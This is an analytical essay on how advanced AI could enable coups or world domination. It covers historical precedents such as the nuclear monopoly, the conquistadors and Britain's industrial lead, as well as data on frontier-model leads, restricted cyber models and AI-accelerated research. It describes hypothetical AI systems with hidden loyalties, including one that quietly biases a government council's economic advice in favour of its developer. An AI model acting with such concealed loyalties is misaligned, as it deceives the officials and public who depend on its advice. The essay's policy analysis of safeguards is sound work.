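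In one scenario, a head of state puts advanced AI under a new agency and uses it to win elections by landslides. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on another country, takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The landslides depend on AI being extremely persuasive. Without them, he would need other ways to control the legislature and courts, but elected leaders have sometimes gained that control without AI.

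Courts and voters would have more time to respond to gradual erosion than to a military coup, but each step might seem too small or too legal to justify provoking a crisis.

### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

A small group might gain control without a coup. In Hadshar's fictional story of Apex AI, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue by 2032. The president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. A government council uses an AI that runs on Apex's technology and quietly favours the company. The council's economic models predict disaster if the president blocks the merger, and he drops the plan.

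*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains why governments might let this happen. Governments invest in schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Citizens can also vote leaders out or threaten to revolt. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the financial reason to invest in citizens once AI does most of the work. People without wages would also have less power to make demands.

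*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, also considers a future in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Drago and Laine compare this future with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people or ask for their consent.

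The evidence from such countries is mixed. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had long-ruling autocrats and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

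Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. An autocrat who fears a revolt may spend oil money on welfare to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from an autocrat made rich by AI. He could detect most threats early and use drones against an uprising, so his generosity would last only as long as he chose.

Masi and Ricciuti, also cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

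It is also unclear how much of the damage natural resources cause. Oil provides a large share of revenue wherever other industries have failed, so bad government may sometimes come before dependence on oil. Drago and Laine use the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example, but they quote the World Bank, which attributes the country's poverty to war, instability and authoritarian rule. Minerals may have made these problems worse without being their main cause.

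The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Drago and Laine draw. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens is dangerous where institutions are weak, but established democracies can survive it. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and there is no example of a state that doesn't need its people at all.

AI also differs from oil in that companies compete to build better and cheaper models, which could pass most of the gains to customers instead of a few owners. This would reduce the power of AI companies, but if AI replaced workers, the state could still lose its reason to invest in them.

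The shift should be visible in public accounts. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments come to depend on AI companies as heavily as oil states depend on oil. Oil provides about 75 percent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes averaged 11.5 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022.

### Safeguards and the steps they block

Forethought recommends rules for using AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of access and authority. The table lists the main safeguards, the steps they could block, and the main difficulty with each.

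| Safeguard | Step it could block | Chief difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI carries out illegal orders | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
| Divide control of military AI among several officials | One leader orders the weapons to take over | Armed forces also want fast decisions |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Secretly loyal AI enters the government or army | Auditors need good AI and full access |
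| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One developer gains control of the army | One developer may be far ahead |
| Secure important systems before hacking AI spreads | Plotters hack weapons or AI advisers | Finding flaws also helps attackers |
| Oversee weapons research and adaptable factories | A company or leader builds a private force | Civilian factories can switch to weapons |
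| Share strategic AI with legislators, auditors and the public | A few people have the only capable AI | Some capabilities are dangerous to share |
| Ban partisan use of government AI | A leader erodes democratic checks | The leader may control enforcement |

Companies would also have to protect their models from their own executives. Forethought suggests having different teams control different stages of development and several people review the code. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could tell if someone changed the model. Auditors would still have to check the model for hidden loyalties before developers stored its fingerprint.

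Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. It also raises the possibility of forbidding them to fire on their own country's citizens. Both measures would have to work even when the president was giving the orders.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that legislators or rival companies might notice and resist. It also thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if seizing power were easy. This is a good reason to adopt even imperfect safeguards, but they would do less to stop someone already determined to seize power.

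Some measures that protect against one group seizing power help another group do so. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. A single national AI project could improve security and reduce pressure to race, but Forethought recommends avoiding one unless necessary to reduce other risks. If the project's models had hidden loyalties, the army and its auditors might both depend on those models.

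## What earlier technological leads did for those who held them

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates this monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The monopoly is the closest modern precedent for AI supremacy, since one state alone had a weapon that could destroy a city, but the United States did not gain control of the Soviet Union, its main rival. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a much smaller technological lead. Britain's industrial lead lasted most of a century and helped it rule a quarter of the world, but Britain never ruled the other great powers.

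### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, in *Tempting Fate* (2019), gives totals of 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the Air Force could prepare only two a day, so preparing all 50 bombs in the 1948 arsenal would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Crews typically missed by about 10,100 feet, almost two miles, which was too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

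The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of officers what a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days would achieve if it succeeded. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. It concluded that the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, and that the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

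Even this estimate was generous to the attacker. Harmon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that a typical bomb would miss by 3,000 feet, when LeMay's crews typically missed by more than three times as far. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the conclusions, although they thought nobody could firmly predict how bombing would affect Soviet morale.

The Soviet Union could also threaten Europe in return. By Avey's account, it had about 175 divisions, while Western forces in Europe had about ten, and American officials thought it could overrun the continent in about six months. The United States would then have had to fight a long conventional war to win Europe back.

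American diplomats tried to use the monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. The Baruch Plan, which they presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, would have given an international authority control of the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. Violators would have faced immediate punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have kept its own bombs until adequate controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up verification afterwards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months.

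Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The American monopoly made a Soviet bomb more urgent, and the United States could not prevent one without going to war. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in favour of the control plan, according to State Department records. Two days later it cut the last land routes to West Berlin.

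Stalin hoped that the blockade would stop the Western powers from creating a West German state, or at least drive them out of Berlin. They supplied the city by air instead, and in May 1949 he gave up without achieving either aim. Avey thinks that fear of a nuclear war helps to explain his caution. Soviet forces never jammed the radar that guided the airlift, and they let food and coal into the western sectors from their own zone. But Avey found little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin, so he infers that they did from their behaviour and their general fear of the bomb. The 60 B-29 bombers that the United States sent to Britain during the crisis could not carry nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders probably knew this.

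The American nuclear monopoly probably made the Soviet Union somewhat more cautious. In 1946 the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits, though it had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after World War II. It became more stubborn in negotiations because its leaders did not want to seem intimidated, and it kept its hold on Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly.

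A more ruthless government might have gained more. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher and normally a committed pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American lead also ended just as it was about to become much more useful. Department of Energy figures show 299 weapons in 1950 and 841 in 1952, when the arsenal had about 12 times the explosive power it had in 1949. If the first Soviet test had come three years later, the United States would have had almost five times as many bombs as in 1949 while it was still the only nuclear power. The case is therefore strong evidence that a new weapon doesn't bring control immediately, but weaker evidence about a monopoly that lasts long enough for its holder to build a large arsenal.

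### The conquistadors

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs, but only in a single sentence. The comparison needs more care, because weapons explain only part of the conquest.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Steel swords, armour and horses let small groups of Spaniards fight off far larger forces on open ground. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants in one afternoon.

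These advantages did not win the war in Mexico on their own. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred of them. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs and kept its alliance with Cortés. When he besieged the capital the next year, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Disease probably helped Pizarro too. Many historians think an epidemic that spread ahead of the Spaniards killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had just won the civil war that followed when Pizarro arrived.

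Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attributes the conquest to disease and divisions among the peoples of the Americas as well as to steel. Where the Spaniards lacked these advantages, they often failed. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory for more than two centuries.

Daniel Kokotajlo draws a different lesson in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), arguing that a modest lead in technology and experience can be enough for a takeover if the attacker is good at exploiting local politics. His third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 without an epidemic to help him. This is good evidence against explaining such conquests by disease alone. However, the Portuguese gained ports and a share of the sea trade but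 did not conquer the large states inland.

An AI leader could recruit allies, as Cortés did. Mateusz quotes Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. A leader would then need to overpower only the states that refused. But China and the United States have watched each other's AI programmes for years, whereas the Aztecs had never heard of Spain and had no chance to copy its weapons before the war. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what Cortés had done in Mexico a decade earlier. A superintelligent system might surprise its opponents as badly, but only if it could do things they had not foreseen from their own, weaker systems.

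### Britain's industrial lead

Britain had a technological lead for much longer. In 1982, the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated countries' past shares of world manufacturing, though his figures for the early years are rough.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3 percent | 0.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 33.3 percent |
| 1830 | 9.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 29.8 percent |
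| 1860 | 19.9 percent | 7.2 percent | 4.9 percent | 19.7 percent |
| 1880 | 22.9 percent | 14.7 percent | 8.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 1900 | 18.5 percent | 23.6 percent | 13.2 percent | 6.2 percent |
| 1913 | 13.6 percent | 32.0 percent | 14.8 percent | 3.6 percent |

Britain's share was very large for a country with about 2 percent of the world's people, but it was far from a majority, and the United States had overtaken Britain by 1900.

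Factories gave Britain's armed forces weapons that non-industrial states could not match. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, steam-powered gunboats fought their way up Chinese rivers, and China had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. But the East India Company began its conquest of India in 1757, before the factories existed, with an army of mostly Indian soldiers and the help of Indian bankers. Industry later enlarged the empire and reduced the cost of holding it.

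Britain's lead helped it much less against other great powers. Britain fought Russia in the 1850s alongside France and the Ottoman Empire, and it didn't prevent the unification of Germany, which became its most dangerous rival.

Britain also failed to keep its technology to itself. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in England, evaded the ban in 1789 and built similar machines in Rhode Island from memory. After the restrictions ended, British firms made money by selling machines and building railways abroad, which helped other countries catch up. AI companies have a similar incentive to sell access to their models.

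The most important difference between earlier leads and one in AI is speed. Britain's share of world manufacturing took 80 years to rise from 4 to 23 percent, in an economy that grew by 2 or 3 percent a year, so rivals had two generations to copy what Britain did. Rivals of a country growing by 30 percent a year would have much less time. Britain's experience is therefore a poor guide to an AI lead that widens as fast as some people expect.

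### Adoption against invention

Several scholars think that inventing a technology first matters less than adopting it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by adopting a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, more widely than its rivals do. Wide adoption takes decades and depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

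Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he credits Britain's rise more to its many mechanics, who put iron machinery to use across different trades, than to its famous cotton industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan dominated important parts of the electronics industry, such as memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this partly to America's larger supply of computer engineers and wider use of computers.

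If he is right, a state that builds the best AI could still lose to one that uses slightly worse AI in more places. But his theory is about economic growth over decades, so it gives little reason to rule out a sudden military advantage, such as a weapon that only one side has.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies were better at working out how to fight with them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation than carriers do.

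Followers don't always have the advantage in Horowitz's argument. If a technology is hard to adopt, the first armed force to adopt it well may keep its lead for longer, because rivals have to reorganise too. A rival could steal an AI model in a day and still need years to change its chain of command and how it trains and promotes its personnel.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the same reasoning to AI as a whole. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of methods, such as language models; the making of useful products, such as AI code editors; the early adoption of those products; and the slower changes in organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so society may change slowly even if models improve quickly.

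Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which acknowledges Ding's influence. They complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new tool overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. They also point to American air traffic control, which still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century. Better technology has long existed, so more inventions would not solve the problem.

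Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed AI that improves itself. They replied that such AI would still face bottlenecks outside the system that improving its design could not remove. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve self-improvement.

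Alexander also doubted that human performance is near any natural limit, since evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses their point, because people forecast in teams and with tools, including AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than such teams at forecasting events like elections. If they are right, a government could not rely on even very advanced AI to predict how its rivals would react to an ultimatum.

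Part of their position is hard to test. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and they call their thesis both a prescription and a prediction. They also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, since it is about how fast AI has effects, not how fast it develops. Fast adoption where law, habit and organisation have usually slowed it would count against the thesis.

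### If AI supplies the missing skill

The countries that succeeded in Ding's account needed decades to train their engineers, but AI might do the engineers' work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large numbers of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, so a state could in effect turn capital into labour. Its power would depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had. Early owners of electric motors had to find people who could redesign factories around the motors, whereas an owner of AI could ask the AI to plan the redesign, write the software and train the staff.

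This is the best reason to doubt that past rates of adoption apply to AI, but it holds only for some obstacles. More engineering labour would help a hospital that can't afford programmers. It would do much less for air traffic control, where the obstacles are institutional, and it wouldn't persuade a general to trust an untested system or speed up physical processes such as concrete setting.

But a state that wants to dominate others needs only a few laboratories, weapons factories and military units to adopt AI, not its hospitals and insurers. A determined government can exempt those few organisations from many of the usual rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from civilian work, where nobody can order such exemptions. New organisations can also avoid the difficulty of changing old ones, as factories designed for electric power did. In this respect, slow adoption across the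 economy is only weak protection against a small group that adopts AI quickly.

The other objection to these precedents is that no earlier technology did its own research. This is almost true, although engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools and use computers to design faster computers. Both produced long periods of steady improvement, but people still had to supply the ideas. If AI supplied them, the precedents would no longer cover the most important part of the process, and whether AI supremacy is realistic would depend on how much AI speeds up further AI research, which economists try to model.

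### Reading a few chosen cases

No leader in these three cases came to dominate the world, but three cases are too few to establish how often a lead brings domination. Even if they were independent and typical, a chance of domination as high as 63 percent for each lead would be consistent with this record at the usual 95 percent level, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. With 20 such cases and the same result, the upper limit would still be about 14 percent.

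The cases are also not typical, since people remember Cortés because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 men and similar weapons, and only four members of his expedition are known to have reached Mexico. Comparisons between AI and the conquests that leave out such failures will overrate what a lead in weapons can do. Sceptics also choose their cases selectively. Mateusz mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have often driven outsiders away by force. As he admits, outsiders have little to gain there. The island shows that a huge lead doesn't bring control when taking it would require more effort than the stronger side will accept, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the stronger side badly wanted the island.

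In other cases a lead brought conquest, at least for a time. In New Zealand, the northern Māori chief Hongi Hika acquired several hundred muskets in 1821, when many of his rivals had few or none. His forces killed or enslaved thousands of people, though he never ruled the country. Other tribes began trading flax for muskets, and by the 1830s most had enough to make such one-sided raids rare.

The Aztecs were defeated two years after Cortés landed, while the Māori took roughly a decade to close the gap in muskets. The Soviet Union matched the American bomb in four years, before the United States had an arsenal that could decide a war. Each outcome depended partly on whether the weaker side could get the technology before the stronger side had used it to win. For AI, the time a follower needs to catch up is therefore more informative than any of these analogies.

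## How large and how lasting leads in AI have been

Since early 2024, no company has had the best AI model for long, and the best Chinese models have trailed the American ones by roughly half a year. These comparisons mostly cover released models, and the few American companies that own most of the chips keep some of their strongest systems from the public.

### Turnover at the top

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score published by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, citing Epoch's count, reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that first place had changed 17 times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

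Some of these 17 changes replaced one model with another from the same company. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies over a slightly longer period, so at least five of the 17 were within a single company. A company's lead has therefore lasted two to three months on average.

The margins were also small. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for some leading American and Chinese models, with the uncertainty range for each.

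| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146–158 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | November 2025 | 153.5 | 151–161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145–155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google, US | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154–165 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, US | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153–164 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148–159 |
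| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, US | April 2026 | 159.4 | 156–167 |

The three strongest American models are within about three points of each other, and their ranges overlap heavily, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. Epoch AI also recalculates all scores when new results arrive, which can shift old rankings slightly.

The turnover has continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the flagship released eleven weeks earlier, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24.

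The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over other models has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. But percentages mean little on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because its zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, a lead of 159 to 150 would grow from 6 percent to 18 percent with no change in the models. The lead in points or in months is a better measure.

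Every model that has led Epoch's index came from an American company. Rapid turnover at the top of the index is therefore good evidence that no single company is pulling away, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the United States is. The American lead would count towards AI supremacy only if the government could also use the companies' best models as it wished.

### How far followers trail

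Epoch measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Since the leading open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, are Chinese, this is also a rough measure of China's lag.

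Epoch's method favours the follower, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 percent of simulated recalculations of the scores. If the follower must actually score higher, the lag grows to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, and the best score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

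Even six or seven months may be too low, for two more reasons. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The leading American companies also do not always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A gap in cyber ability matters more for AI supremacy than a gap on a general index, because hacking is one of the most direct ways to turn an AI lead into power. The estimate also helps confirm the general gap with a different kind of test.

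A Chinese lag of about half a year fits the better evidence, though some reports say that China has already caught up. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* puts Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni within three points of the American leaders on Epoch's index, and says that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found American and Chinese models trading places at the top of performance rankings. But Epoch's own scores put another Alibaba model, Qwen 3.6 Max, more than seven points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

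### Who owns the chips

Computing power is distributed far less evenly than test scores. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they identified, and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019. These shares are uncertain because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and China has reasons to hide its largest machines.

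Spending is widening the leaders' advantage. According to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, a sum few governments could match and 77 percent more than the year before.

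Chip production is even more concentrated, but no single country controls all of it. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The United States can use this supply chain to slow China down as long as its allies cooperate, but a war over Taiwan could cut off the American supply of chips as well.

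So far, more computing power has not guaranteed a better model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5. Moonshot used about an eleventh as many for Kimi K2.5 and came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Elon Musk's xAI used about 86 times as many for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Epoch calls the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the differences are so large that the conclusion would hold despite considerable errors.

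Followers need less computing power because leaders have already found out what works. They can read published research, hire people who know the methods, and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models. But the cost of the final training run doesn't include experiments or running the model for users. A country with few chips might match the best model but be able to run only a small number of copies.

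### Capabilities reserved for chosen users

In 2026 the leading companies began to restrict their models' strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organisations, according to its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though it had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply.

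OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Other users get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic restricts access to the models so that selected organisations in its Project Glasswing can find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. If that was true, a private company was deciding which banks, software makers and governments could defend themselves with the best available tool. Forethought lists exclusive access as a risk factor for coups. This is a mild form of it, because there are many users and Anthropic can monitor what they do.

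The exclusivity may not last. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached the critical level for cybersecurity. One of them, Sol, is an inexpensive model for everyday work, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. If Chinese developers stay 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks and keep publishing their models' weights, people will soon be able to run comparable systems without those filters. In that case, restricting access would give defenders about half a year to prepare.

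### What the laboratories have not released

Outsiders can only rank models they can test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the model's safeguards redirected about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model. The score therefore measured the product customers could buy, which may be less capable than the underlying model.

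Companies also use new models internally before they release them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, one that had finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October.

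The lag between released models can differ from the real lag because developers may use their models internally for different lengths of time before releasing them. Suppose a follower's releases come six months after equivalent ones from the leader. If the leader uses each new model internally for three months before release and the follower for only one, the follower is actually eight months behind. If both wait three months, the real lag is still six. Outsiders know little about how long Chinese developers wait, so they can't say how much release dates understate the American lead.

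### How much research AI already does

An internal lead matters most if the unreleased models speed up the next round of research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people supervised it. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

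A large share of the work does not necessarily mean much faster progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research. This finding was also self-reported, and the company was less certain in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the unpublished version of the report was just below twofold, and the company considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

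METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. For its new study, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results:

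- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the acceleration was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Roughly 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI, though METR is very unsure of this number. Faster growth in training compute did not cause it.
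- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

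This is the best public evidence so far that research feedback has begun, and it is stronger than the survey that Cunningham and colleagues had to use, but outsiders still can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. Publishing it would also help Anthropic's competitors.

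The result depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration is only 1.4-fold when the data include models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that rivals tune their models more to the tests. Anthropic may also be speeding up more than the others, which would be the first sign of a widening lead. The comparison can't establish this, because METR saw unreleased models only at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that nothing has changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

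METR also disputes how Anthropic applied its own rules. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for research acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic is not the only company making progress on AI self-improvement. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement. If several companies get the same boost from self-improvement at about the same time, that boost alone will not give any of them a growing lead.

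### Is the market becoming multipolar?

Chatham House argued in 2026 that it will become harder for any one or two countries to dominate AI. It cited four trends: a boom in military and dual-use AI, closer ties between technology companies and their governments, a push by many countries for their own technology, and fears that AI investment is a bubble. Military budgets could support developers in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. If the bubble burst, attention might shift from costly frontier models to cheap open-weight ones.

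At the frontier, however, the best models on Epoch's index are American, followed by Chinese ones, and Chatham House agrees that the two countries are "firmly in the lead". The bubble had not burst by late 2026, and planned spending was rising sharply. A Korean or French company that builds on an open-weight Chinese model still depends on foreign developers for the next version and on foreign chips to run it.

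Chatham House is more persuasive about the spread of AI through the economy and the search for uses, which it treats as separate races. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models, so a country can have capable AI that no foreign company can switch off. That would make a leader's economic pressure less effective, though it might do little to protect the country against a much better weapon.

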